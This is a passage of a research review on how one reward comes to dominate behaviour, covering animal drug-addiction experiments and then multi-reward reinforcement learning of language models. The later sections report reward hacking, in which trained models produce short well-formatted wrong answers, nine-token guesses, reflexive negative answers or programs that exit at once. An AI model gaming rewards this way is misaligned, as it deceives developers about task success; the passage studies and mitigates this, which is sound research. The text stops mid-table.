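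Other results fit the theory less well. In Costa and colleagues' experiment, much larger rewards did not make students' clicking more persistent, although more frequent rewards generally did. Cohen, Riley and Weigle (1993), in *Tests of Behavior Momentum in Simple and Multiple Schedules with Rats and Pigeons*, found the predicted effect of reward rate when each animal worked under several rates within a session, but not when it worked under one rate at a time. Many of the runway experiments also gave each rat one reward size at a time, which may be why their results contradict the theory.

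Extinction is an awkward test in any case, since stopping a rich reward changes the animal's situation more than stopping a poor one. Nevin and colleagues later added this to their equation:

$$\log_{10}\frac{B_t}{B_0}=-\frac{t\,(u+vR)}{\sqrt{R}}$$

$B_0$ is the rate of responding before extinction, $B_t$ is the rate after time $t$, and $R$ is the rate of reward in training. The constant $u$ represents the loss of the link between response and reward, and $vR$ represents the change in the situation, which grows with $R$. The square root of $R$ is the analogue of mass.

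With invented values of 1 for $u$, 0.01 for $v$ and 1 for $t$, an animal trained at a reward rate of 25 keeps 56 per cent of its responding. The figure is 63 per cent at a rate of 100, 56 per cent at 400 and 38 per cent at 1,600. Persistence therefore rises with reward rate up to a point, then falls. If larger rewards act like more frequent ones, which the experiment with students makes doubtful, the same equation could describe both the persistent pigeons and the rats that gave up.

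Momentum also seems to depend on stable conditions. The Behaviorist Book Club reports that when Craig and colleagues (2016) kept changing how often pigeons earned food, the birds' responding became less resistant to extinction. A reward that rises every week also keeps changing, so it might build less momentum than a large, constant reward.

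## Escalating drug intake and the loss of other rewards

In addiction, the most familiar example of one reward dominating behaviour, a person takes more and more of a drug while other interests fall away. This pattern seems to fit the hypothesis about growing rewards well, but animal experiments on addiction rarely test whether a growing reward caused the dominance, since most of them study escalating intake while keeping each dose the same size. They can still show what keeps a dominant behaviour going and what happens to the competing drives.

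### Longer access, higher intake

Until 1998, researchers usually gave rats access to cocaine for three hours a day or less, which kept their daily intake steady. Serge Ahmed and George Koob then compared 12 rats that had one hour a day with 12 that had six. As Koob reports in *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, intake stayed stable in the rats with one hour. The rats with six hours were taking significantly more by the fifth session, and their intake kept rising over the 22 sessions.

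Rats with long access to cocaine take more of it only partly because longer sessions leave room for more doses. In *Protracted Abstinence From Extended Cocaine Self-Administration Is Associated With Hypodopaminergic Activity*, rats with long access also took more and more during the first hour of each session, when rats with short access had the same opportunity. Long access also makes rats work harder for the drug on a progressive ratio schedule.

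Ahmed and Koob's rats also adjusted to the dose, taking fewer infusions when each contained more cocaine, although after escalation the rats with long access took almost twice as much as the others at every dose. Smokers similarly compensate when their cigarettes contain less nicotine, as Cohen and George (2013) report in *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure*. If animals aim for a certain amount of a drug, an imposed increase in the dose may lead them to take it less often, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they would spend a larger share of their time on it.

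Rats with long access also escalate their intake of heroin and methamphetamine. Rats given nicotine in 21-hour sessions escalated their intake when the sessions were separated by a day or two, but not when they were daily, so session length is not the only factor.

A later experiment also measured the rats' reward threshold, which is the weakest brain stimulation an animal will work for. A higher threshold means a less responsive reward system. Cocaine lowers the threshold while it acts, and withdrawal raises it. In rats with six hours of access, the threshold had not returned to normal by the start of the next session, so it climbed from day to day. It did not climb in rats with one hour of access or in rats that received no cocaine. The thresholds rose before intake did, and the two were highly correlated. Because the thresholds rose first, they are harder to explain as a by-product of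 heavier use, although longer daily exposure could have caused both.

### A shifted set point

Koob explains these results with the opponent-process theory of Richard Solomon and John Corbit. A drug produces a pleasant response, and the brain counters it with an unpleasant one that starts later and fades slowly. With repeated use, the pleasant response weakens and the unpleasant one grows. If the next dose comes before the unpleasant response has faded, the animal starts from a lower mood each time and takes the drug increasingly for relief. Koob attributes the unpleasant response partly to a weakened reward system and partly to the brain's stress systems, which use a signalling molecule called CRF. Drugs that block CRF reduced the extra intake in rats with long access to cocaine, heroin or nicotine.

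Another way to describe this is that the brain maintains a set point, as a thermostat does, and drug use moves it. According to *The traps of adaptation*, which compares several theories of addiction, when the set point is low, a small dose produces euphoria and going without the drug has no effect. As the set point rises, the same dose no longer produces euphoria, and abstinence becomes unpleasant.

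Mehdi Keramati and colleagues turned this into a learning model. The animal has an internal level $h$ and a set point $h^*$, and a dose is rewarding if it brings the level closer to the set point. In a simple version, a dose that raises the level by $k$ has the reward

$$r = (h^*-h)^2 - (h^*-h-k)^2$$

Suppose the drug level starts at 0, each dose raises it by 1, and the body eliminates none of the drug between doses. With a set point of 4, successive doses are worth 7, 5, 3 and 1. A fifth would be worth −1, so the animal stops at four. Repeated use then raises the set point to 8. The first dose is now worth 15, though it is the same size as before, and the animal takes eight doses instead of four.

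If the experimenter now doubles the size of each dose, the animal in this model takes half as many doses, just as the rats took fewer infusions of a stronger solution. This would leave it more time for other things, at least until the set point moved again.

In *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*, the simulated user's set point deteriorates during drug use and improves during healthy behaviour, so how long the drug dominates depends on how quickly the set point recovers. Koob reports that some of the raised thresholds in withdrawal last up to a week.

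### Wanting without more liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge offer a different explanation. They distinguish "liking" a reward, the pleasure of consuming it, from "wanting" it, an urge that cues such as the sight of a syringe can trigger. Their theory, set out in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), is that repeated intermittent drug use makes dopamine-related brain systems more reactive in vulnerable people. Cues then trigger stronger wanting, even if the drug gives the same pleasure as before or less. The change can last for years after the person stops taking the drug.

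According to this theory, the amount of pleasure a reward gives does not reliably predict how strongly it will dominate. The theory also predicts that cravings outlast withdrawal, which is hard to explain if people take drugs only to relieve withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge do not claim to explain all drug use. Many people take drugs for relief or company and never develop such cravings.

The best recent test of these mechanisms against each other is *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration* (Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues, 2026), which used a constant dose. The researchers gave 37 rats ten two-hour sessions with cocaine, then six-hour sessions. At three points they also injected each rat with a fixed amount of cocaine and measured how much it ran about. Over the experiment this response grew in 14 rats and shrank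 in 22, but the two groups took equal amounts of cocaine, so neither growing sensitivity to the drug's stimulating effect nor growing tolerance to it explained escalation.

Rats that moved around more in the 15 minutes before the levers appeared, and poked their noses more often into the place where the cocaine lever would emerge, later took more cocaine. This anticipatory behaviour late in the two-hour phase correlated with total intake at 0.61 in the first five long sessions and 0.59 in the next five. The correlation had fallen to 0.17 by the last four sessions because the less eager rats had caught up.

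Ramborger and colleagues read this as evidence for wanting, and anticipation did increase after two or three days without the drug, as the theory predicts. But a rat seeking relief from withdrawal would also wait eagerly at the lever, and the researchers mention stress and habit as other explanations. They did not measure reward thresholds, so the experiment does not rule out a shifted set point. Their rats also took more cocaine in the two-hour sessions from the second day onwards, though at that stage some may just have been learning to press the lever.

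The theory's application to opioids is more disputed. Two brain-imaging studies found that heroin or a related drug did not release dopamine in long-term users. Robinson and Berridge reply that those users were taking methadone and had received their last dose only 24 hours before the scan, when tolerance and withdrawal can hide sensitisation. They add that such scans are insensitive, since the 8 to 9 per cent change in signal that morphine produced in healthy former users may reflect a nearly fivefold rise in dopamine. They concede that there is little human evidence and that some of it is contradictory.

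### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Normally, learning stops once a reward is fully expected. David Redish proposed in 2004 that addictive drugs prevent this because they stimulate the dopamine system directly. In *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling as an addiction, the result appears as a kind of "hyper-learning" about the cues that accompany the drug. Redish added a drug term $D$ to the usual prediction error:

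$$\delta = \max\{R + \gamma V(S') - V(S) + D,\; D\}$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $V(S)$ is the value the agent expected, and $V(S')$ is the value of the situation it reaches. The error never falls below $D$, however high the agent's expectation already is, so each dose makes the drug seem better than expected.

The table compares three rewards, with a learning rate of 0.1 and nothing further to come after each reward. The first is a food reward of 2 and the second a drug with the same ordinary reward and a $D$ of 1. The third is a food reward that starts at about 2 and grows by 0.1 each time:

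| Rewards received | Learned value of constant food | Learned value of constant drug dose | Learned value of growing food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 21.0 | 21.1 |

In this model, a constant dose of a drug has almost the same effect on learning as a food reward that keeps growing, although the drug user's rising estimate is wrong and the estimate for the food reflects a real increase. This is the closest any theory of addiction comes to the hypothesis about rising rewards. When the food stops growing, its learned value levels off within a few dozen trials, and it falls if the food shrinks, but the drug's learned value rises with every further dose.

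Some direct evidence supports Redish's idea. In animals that took cocaine, dopamine responded to both the cue and the drug, whereas with a fully expected natural reward, only the response to the cue should remain. Results from tests in humans are less clear.

But the model's prediction about blocking has failed. Kamin's rats learned nothing about a second cue when the first already predicted the outcome. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that all the cues present share one prediction, so the added cue has nothing left to predict. Blocking is a demanding test because the second cue precedes the reward as reliably as the first, so the animal would learn about it if pairing were enough. Dopamine neurons show blocking with ordinary rewards. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that they do not respond when no reward follows a blocked cue, even after many pairings, because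 none was expected.

In Redish's model, the prediction error for a drug is never zero, so an animal should always learn about the second cue. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 with rats that worked for cocaine, but blocking occurred. The rats apparently came to expect cocaine fully, as they would food.

The effect of punishment is also hard to reconcile with the model. If a shock worth −5 comes with the drug, the first expression in the equation becomes strongly negative, but the agent uses the larger of the two expressions, so the error is still $D$ and the shock should make no difference, even to a beginner. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* points out that this contradicts animal experiments, in which drug seeking becomes insensitive to harm only after prolonged use. Its alternative model has several levels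 of decision, from abstract plans to detailed actions. Early on, the abstract levels control behavior, and punishment quickly gives the plan to take drugs a negative value. With long use, a strong preference for the drug can build up at the lower levels. Drugs still distort learning in this model, but punishment can have an effect.

### Monkeys that chose cocaine over food

In most of these experiments the animal had little else to do, so higher intake does not show that the drug displaced other rewards. Banks and Negus (2012), in *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration*, looked at the 50 most recent studies in which animals took drugs intravenously and found that only three offered a second reward.

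In an early study, rhesus monkeys could choose between cocaine injections and food, and had no other source of food. For eight days they chose cocaine almost every time and lost 6 to 10 per cent of their body weight. Cocaine's dominance was nearly complete by share of choices, but eight days is a short time, and the result does not show whether the monkeys had lost their appetite or were hungry and chose cocaine anyway.

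Later experiments are more relevant to reward magnitude because they varied the dose. As the dose of cocaine rose from zero to 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, four monkeys chose it over food more and more often. Their rate of responding rose and then fell, probably because large doses also impair movement, so response rate alone would have made the largest doses seem less attractive. When both options are cocaine, monkeys nearly always take the larger dose.

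A larger reward therefore draws choices away from a competing one, as stronger brain stimulation drew rats away from sugar. But the monkeys' choices also depended on food. They chose less cocaine when the food portion was larger, and more cocaine when they were given extra food before the session. In the experiment with four monkeys, the drug was also easier to get, since an injection took ten responses and food took a hundred.

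### Rats that chose something else

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between a lever that delivered an infusion of cocaine and one that gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats sampled each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. Ninety-four per cent of the rats preferred saccharin. They preferred cocaine to plain water, so thirst does not explain the result.

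The researchers then raised the dose of cocaine in steps from 0.25 to 1.5 milligrams, keeping each dose for at least five days. This is the kind of imposed, stepwise increase that the hypothesis describes. The rats moved around more after the larger doses but preferred saccharin just as strongly. The largest dose was half of what causes convulsions, so there was little room to go higher.

Rats also preferred saccharin after heavy cocaine use. Eleven rats, the same ones whose dose also rose within each session, had access to cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks, and their intake rose from 7 to 26 milligrams a day. When given a choice, they quickly came to prefer saccharin, and after ten days none preferred cocaine. Larger doses reduced this preference slightly at most. Another 24 rats had already learned to prefer the cocaine lever while the other lever gave nothing, but they also switched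 once that lever gave saccharin.

Social contact competes with drugs as effectively as sweet tastes do. When Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between time with another rat and either methamphetamine or heroin, most gave up the drug almost entirely, including rats with high scores on tests of addiction-like behaviour. *What does a dollar mean to you?* (2025) reviews a later cocaine study by the same group, in which rats stopped preferring social contact only when the experimenters delayed it substantially or combined it with punishment.

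The alternative to a drug can also be relief from shock. In *Effects of pharmacological and environmental manipulations on choice between fentanyl and shock*, Marcus, Marsh and colleagues (2024) gave rats nine daily choices between an infusion of the opioid fentanyl, followed by a shock, and a lever that let them avoid or escape the shock. Almost all the rats learned to escape shocks but not to avoid them. They typically chose fentanyl only about once per session, even at doses that in other studies had led rats to choose it over food or company.

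The researchers then gave the rats an extra 12 hours of access to fentanyl each night for two weeks. The rats took more fentanyl, lost weight and developed signs of withdrawal, but they did not choose fentanyl more often. The same was true when fentanyl and escape were both available throughout a session, so choosing one did not rule out the other. If escalation measured the growth of a dominant goal, the rats should have chosen fentanyl more often as their intake rose.

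These results are also a problem for Koob's theory, which predicts that withdrawal would make fentanyl more valuable as a source of relief. Marcus and colleagues allow that it may have done so, and conclude only that the relief was weaker than that of escaping a shock.

### Why the results differ

The monkeys and the rats may have chosen differently partly because they are different species, but other studies have found that rats sometimes choose drugs over food too. The alternatives to the drug were also different. Saccharin seems to be exceptionally attractive to rats, and the monkey experiments don't show how monkeys would have chosen between cocaine and an equally attractive food.

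The dose of cocaine strongly affected monkeys' choices between cocaine and food but had almost no effect on rats' choices between cocaine and saccharin. One explanation is that the value of cocaine levels off as the dose rises, as the value of brain stimulation does when stimulation increases. If cocaine's maximum value is above that of ordinary food but below that of saccharin, a rising dose will shift the first choice but not the second. Researchers would need to test one group of animals with several alternatives to confirm this.

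Delay had little effect on rats' choice between cocaine and saccharin. When Lenoir and colleagues delayed saccharin by up to 18 seconds, the rats still chose it most of the time. This suggests that they didn't prefer saccharin just because it acts faster, in less than two seconds compared with about six for cocaine. By contrast, monkeys choosing between two doses of cocaine chose the smaller dose more often as the delay before the larger one increased. Baboons also chose food over a low dose of heroin more often when they had to wait longer between choices.

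Drug history matters for some drugs but not others. When monkeys received extra access to cocaine, their daily intake rose more than tenfold, yet they chose cocaine over food as often as before. Opioid-dependent monkeys, however, chose opioids much more often in withdrawal, and methadone prevented this increase. This supports the idea that relief from withdrawal drives opioid choice, at least when the alternative is food. The evidence that CRF contributes is weaker, because a CRF blocker was less effective than morphine at reducing these choices, although similar drugs had reduced intake in rats with long access.

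### Persistence under punishment

Averages can hide a minority that behaves very differently. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014) trained rats to press one lever for the chance to press another, which delivered cocaine. The rats then had one or six hours of daily access to cocaine for two weeks. Afterwards, in half of the trials, pressing the first lever brought a shock and no cocaine. Some rats could also poke their noses into a hole for sugar solution.

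Without sugar, rats given long access to cocaine reduced their cocaine seeking less than rats given short access. When sugar was available, the two groups no longer differed on average, but the long-access rats split into a majority that stopped seeking cocaine and a minority that continued. Long access made such persistence more common. Sugar helped the other rats stop but did not reduce the proportion that persisted.

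Krasnova, Gerra and colleagues (2017), in *Compulsive methamphetamine taking in the presence of punishment*, found a similar split. After 20 days with methamphetamine, they increased shock strength in steps over five days. Some rats almost stopped taking the drug, and others hardly reduced their intake. Increasing the punishment gradually might help some animals get used to the shocks, but this is a guess because no group received the strongest shock from the start.

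Resistance to shocks is also not always evidence of strong desire. Rats in the food experiment with two levers kept pressing because they had not connected the shocks with their own pressing, and neither drug study rules out that explanation. In the experiments where both levers were always available, rats received hundreds of shocks at the highest fentanyl dose. Marcus and colleagues found that these rats had taken enough fentanyl to impair their movement and had stopped pressing either lever. The number of shocks alone would have wrongly suggested an extremely strong desire for the drug.

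### Are the other drives weaker?

The raised thresholds are the best evidence that long drug use weakens other drives. A rat that needs stronger brain stimulation before it will work for it may also value other rewards less. Koob lists a loss of motivation for natural rewards among the signs of withdrawal in people. The study of rats with long and short access to cocaine also found reduced activity in one group of dopamine cells after long abstinence, so some of the change may last.

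However, a less responsive reward system makes the drug dominant only if the drug keeps a larger share of its value than other rewards do, for example because it also relieves withdrawal. If every reward loses the same proportion of its value, an animal has no reason to divide its time differently.

Tests with real alternatives suggest that the other drives survive. Rats whose cocaine intake had more than tripled still wanted saccharin, and Venniro's rats still wanted company. Pelloux and colleagues provide the most telling comparison because they also measured the persistent rats' interest in sugar. Those rats worked as hard for sugar as the rats that had given up cocaine, before and during punishment, so their persistence did not come from a loss of interest in sugar. At most, the drug had displaced the pursuit of these rewards while the desire for them remained.

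Still, a preference for saccharin over cocaine doesn't prove that saccharin is worth as much to the rat as before, since both might have lost value. Laboratory rats also have few other interests to lose. To detect whether other rewards had weakened, an experimenter would have to measure how hard a rat works for food, play and exploration before and after weeks of heavy drug use, with no drug available during the test.

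### Relapse

People often relapse when they no longer have withdrawal symptoms to relieve. Animal studies imitate this by removing the drug, waiting, and then presenting the cues that had accompanied it. Krasnova and colleagues found that rats pressed a lever for methamphetamine cues more after 30 days of abstinence than after two. Rats that had kept taking the drug despite punishment pressed more at both times than rats that had stopped, but seeking also increased in the rats that had stopped, so abstinence had not removed their tendency to seek the drug.

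Researchers call this growth of seeking over time incubation. Most effects of a past food reward fade instead. Incubation fits the theory of sensitised wanting better than that of a shifted set point, because thresholds should recover during abstinence. Robinson and Berridge also cite effects of opioid cues in people that were still measurable after at least a year without the drug.

Even so, an alternative reward may prevent the usual increase in drug seeking during abstinence. In Venniro's experiments, rats that had given up methamphetamine for social contact did not show this increase. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) found that contact with young rats suppressed cocaine and heroin seeking in relapse tests. Drug seeking may therefore depend as much on what an animal does during abstinence as on how long abstinence lasts.

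### Compulsion or choice?

Some researchers see addiction as a compulsion and others as a pattern of choice. The strongest evidence for the choice view comes from experiments that offer animals an alternative to the drug. Drug taking, like feeding, responds to dose, delay, effort and competing rewards, and most animals with a long history of drug use switch to a better reward when one is available. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes Ahmed and colleagues' argument that models without alternatives mislead researchers, because addiction is a disorder of choosing between values. A rat that takes cocaine for six hours in an otherwise empty box may do so because it has no better option.

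Evidence from humans is consistent with this. In contingency management, patients receive money or other rewards for staying off a drug, and Pelloux and colleagues describe it as the most effective psychosocial treatment for promoting abstinence from cocaine. Cohen and George estimate that between a quarter and a third of smokers smoke only lightly or occasionally. Those who do not escalate have few or no symptoms of dependence. According to Banks and Negus, five of the seven criteria for dependence in the American diagnostic manual of the time concerned how people divide their behaviour between drugs and other things.

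Defenders of the compulsion view can accept that incentives influence most users and still ask why a minority continues when the price is high and a good alternative is available. In the experiment with sugar, long drug use made that minority larger, and contingency management does not work for some patients. Small studies can easily miss such individuals. If one rat in ten is compulsive, a group of 11 will contain none about 31 per cent of the time, so the unanimous preference for saccharin after escalation is less conclusive than it looks. Robinson and Berridge also point to people who sincerely want to stop, feel no withdrawal and expect little pleasure, yet still relapse.

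*Friend of the Devil*, a review of social influences on drug use, endorses the common claim that drugs outcompete natural rewards late in addiction. But it also describes rats that switched their preference from a place associated with cocaine to one associated with company. The claim seems to hold for some individuals and some alternatives, but not for heavy use in general. The choice view better describes most of the animals in these experiments.

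Neither view strongly supports the idea that rising rewards have a special effect. The compulsive minority emerged after long access to a constant dose, and when Lenoir and colleagues raised the dose in steps, the rats' preference for saccharin did not change. Larger doses increased monkeys' choice of cocaine over food, but the experimenters varied the dose within a session, so the result concerns the size of the dose rather than the effect of increasing it gradually.

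## Which reward wins when a language model is trained on several

A rat choosing between cocaine and saccharin receives two separate rewards. A language model in training usually receives a single number, even when its developers want answers that are correct, short and properly formatted. They score each quality separately and add up the scores, a step known as reward aggregation:

$$R = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots + w_Kr_K$$

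Here $r_k$ is the reward for one quality and $w_k$ is its weight. Under GRPO only the ratios between the weights matter, because normalisation cancels any factor they share. Changing these ratios can greatly affect the results. In *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a study of models that reason about videos, four settings of one ratio produced average answer lengths of 468 to 1,180 tokens and accuracy scores of 37.8 to 42.9.

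Adding up the scores also hides which reward they came from. With equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format earns as much as a wrong answer in the right format. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics with equal weights for correctness, format and length. Its average accuracy on three sets of test problems fell from 55.9 to 37.5 per cent, while its format score rose from 26 to 94 and its length score from 56 to 94. Much of the damage came in the five updates between steps 35 and 40, when the average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 and accuracy on the training problems fell from 26 to 9 per cent. The model had come to produce mostly short, well-formatted wrong answers, although none of the three rewards had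 been made larger.

One reward can win because its scores vary more than the other rewards' scores, because its task produces larger gradients, or because it is easier to earn.

### The reward that varies most

Under GRPO, a reward influences the update only if it differs between the answers to a problem. If all of them earn the same format reward, format has no influence, whatever its weight. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much influence each reward has. For large groups of answers and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage $A$ is

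$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The advantage then consists almost entirely of the second reward.

Suppose a model produces four translations of a sentence. One reward gives 1 point for accuracy and the other up to 10 points for readability:

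| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.28 | +0.55 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 | +0.28 | −0.55 |
| D | 0 | 8 | 8 | +1.39 | +0.34 |

Training on the total makes both accurate translations less likely. If readability counted for at most 1 point instead of 10, both would score above average. If a trainer gradually raised that maximum from 1 point to 10, translation A would fall below average at about 1.7 points and translation B at 5.

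MO-GRPO avoids this by normalising each reward within the group before adding them up. With two uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever its scale. In the example, translation B comes out best, and stretching the readability scale does not change the result. GDPO (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), developed at Nvidia, works in much the same way but applies the weights after normalising. Increasing one reward's magnitude therefore has no effect under GDPO, but increasing its weight still does.

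Ichihara and colleagues tested the idea on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Plain GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model rewrote the sentence in plain English, which contained no difficult Japanese words and so scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent when the model was trained with MO-GRPO. GRPO also lowered the accuracy score of Sarashina, a Japanese model, but the damage was less severe, and the judge still preferred the trained model's translations 66 per cent of the time.

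A reward can have high variance and still be uninformative. In a simpler test by the same group, a program chose among 50 actions and received three rewards based on the same underlying values but with different amounts of random noise (standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1). GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, even though they showed more reliably which action was best.

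How much separate normalisation helps depends on the task. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, compared GDPO with GRPO on writing database queries and following instructions. GDPO was ahead by 2.0 and 0.6 percentage points for two models on database queries, and by 0.3 and 0.1 points on instruction following. All the rewards in these comparisons were either 0 or 1, so there may have been few differences in scale for normalisation to correct.

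### Tasks with larger gradients

Developers also train one model on several tasks, each with its own problems and reward. They don't add these rewards together, but all the tasks change the same parameters. In *ARROW*, Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent on six Atari games whose rewards differed by three orders of magnitude. The games with the highest returns dominated the updates, and learning suffered on the others until the researchers rescaled each game's rewards by a fixed factor.

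However, equalising the rewards does not equalise the gradients. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026) trained language models with GRPO and drew problems from each task equally often. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on basic arithmetic and two harder kinds of mathematics. The squared gradients from arithmetic were up to 33 times as large as those from the other tasks, so the gradients themselves were up to 5.7 times as large, as if the learning rate for arithmetic had been higher by the same factor.

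Arithmetic had larger gradients but improved least in the second half of training, which suggests that the gradients were not larger because it had more to gain. In another mix of tasks, programming had squared gradients up to 15 times as large as those from mathematics, but one of the smallest gains. Differences in reward, advantage or answer length did not explain the imbalance in gradients.

Wu and colleagues also tried choosing more problems from the tasks with larger gradients, which should raise average accuracy if gradient size is a good guide to what a model can still learn. This lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the three mathematics tasks from 69.7 to 66.0 per cent and raised a smaller model's from 63.3 to 64.2 per cent.

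The researchers did not train a model with equalised gradients for comparison, so they showed the imbalance but not how much it hurt the other tasks. This is also a weaker form of dominance than in the case of the tidy wrong answers. The model does arithmetic only when given an arithmetic problem, so improving at arithmetic takes no time away from programming. The two tasks compete for influence over the parameters, whereas correctness and brevity compete over the same answer.

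### The reward that is easiest to earn

Two rewards of the same size and weight can still affect training very unequally if one is easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 updates, the model earned nearly the full length reward, and its correctness had dropped. This happened under both GRPO and GDPO, so normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, did not stop the model from favouring the easier one at first. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered less and began to decline after about 400 updates.

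*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains this pull with a small mathematical model in which a program can answer a problem in three ways. A null answer earns nothing. An easy answer always earns the easy reward, such as the one for brevity, and is also correct with probability $\eta$. A careful answer earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise, it doesn't earn the easy reward and is correct with probability $\rho$.

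Li and colleagues call aggregation symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves the total unchanged, as with equal weights. If each reward is worth 1 point and the program receives their sum, the easy answer's average lead over the careful one is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

This quantity is positive unless careful answers always succeed or both rewards always come together. When it is positive, GRPO moves, by the theorem, towards giving the easy answer every time from any starting point, even if the model gives careful answers far more often at first.

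With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, careful answers are right 91 per cent of the time and easy ones 10 per cent. The careful answer earns 1.01 points on average and the easy one 1.10. Unless training also rewards variety, this lead of 0.09 is enough for the easy answer to dominate completely. This can happen without either reward growing or being larger than the other.

The takeover can be slow, and correctness may improve first. In one calculation, the program started with 45 per cent careful answers, 5 per cent easy ones and 50 per cent null ones. Careful answers became more common before the easy ones overtook them, and the easy answer took about 10,000 updates to reach 99 per cent. With less favourable settings, it took a million. The proof also uses the average update and ignores the randomness of real training, so it shows which reward wins in the long run, but not whether it wins within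 the few hundred updates of a typical experiment.

### Bare guesses and negative answers

Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, for 500 updates on difficult mathematics problems. A correct answer earned one reward and an answer of fewer than 200 tokens earned the other. The table shows pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, and the average length of an answer:

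| Reward during training | Pass@4, 1.7B | Tokens, 1.7B | Pass@4, 4B | Tokens, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity, equal weights | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Brevity rewarded only if the answer is correct | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

When the two rewards had equal weights, both models stopped reasoning and gave only a guess of about nine tokens. For example, the models were asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. The smaller model worked through the problem and correctly answered 4 when trained on correctness alone, but answered 1 without any reasoning when trained on both rewards.

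The larger model still scored higher by guessing than it had before training. Its original answers averaged 497 tokens, close to the limit of 512, so many were probably cut off before reaching a result. Training on correctness alone is a more informative comparison, and it led to nearly three times the score of the guesses.

MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, did not prevent the collapse, and the larger model's pass@4 was 0.217. The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, and in some versions of the mathematical model a policy trained with it keeps giving careful answers. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse either, and a weight of 1 kept the models from learning much.

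In a second experiment, the easy reward went to any answer that was a negative number, although only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative solution. With equal weights, the smaller model gave a negative answer 99.9 per cent of the time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.026. The result was similar in programming when there was a reward for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The smaller model wrote programs that exited at once and solved none of the test problems.

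The collapse is common but not universal. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters learned normally for most of its training under the reward for negative answers, then fell from about 71 per cent accuracy to 4 per cent. Under the brevity reward, it switched between guessing and reasoning and ended at 58 per cent. Some Llama models stayed reasonably accurate under a brevity reward because they reasoned within the limit. Yuan and colleagues found that equal weights raised the accuracy of an older mathematics model from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent.

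A second reward can even reduce the shortcuts that the first encourages. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators with a reward for including the requested objects. The generators included the objects but often left out the background. Adding a reward based on human preferences restored the backgrounds and made the problem milder and slower to appear, although the shortcuts could still dominate with enough training. The added reward favored something the generators had been neglecting, whereas a wrong answer could receive the full brevity reward.

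### Why a smaller weight may not be enough

Giving the easy reward a smaller weight did not reliably prevent collapse. Li and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model with weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the reward for negative answers. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100 per cent negative answers and an accuracy of 2 to 3 per cent, compared with 31 per cent when the model was trained on correctness alone. On the larger model, weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers worked, with a pass@4 of 0.616. The same weights failed on that model with the brevity reward, and pass@4 was 0.213.

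Normalisation is part of the reason. Suppose none of eight answers to a hard problem is correct and two of them are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. After normalisation, the short answers have an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the weight were 1.

Li and colleagues calculated how small the weight must be in their mathematical model when no answer can earn both rewards. The table gives the largest safe weight for the easy reward, as a fraction of the weight for correctness:

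| How often careful answers succeed | No division by the spread | GRPO, mostly careful at the start | GRPO, mostly easy answers at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
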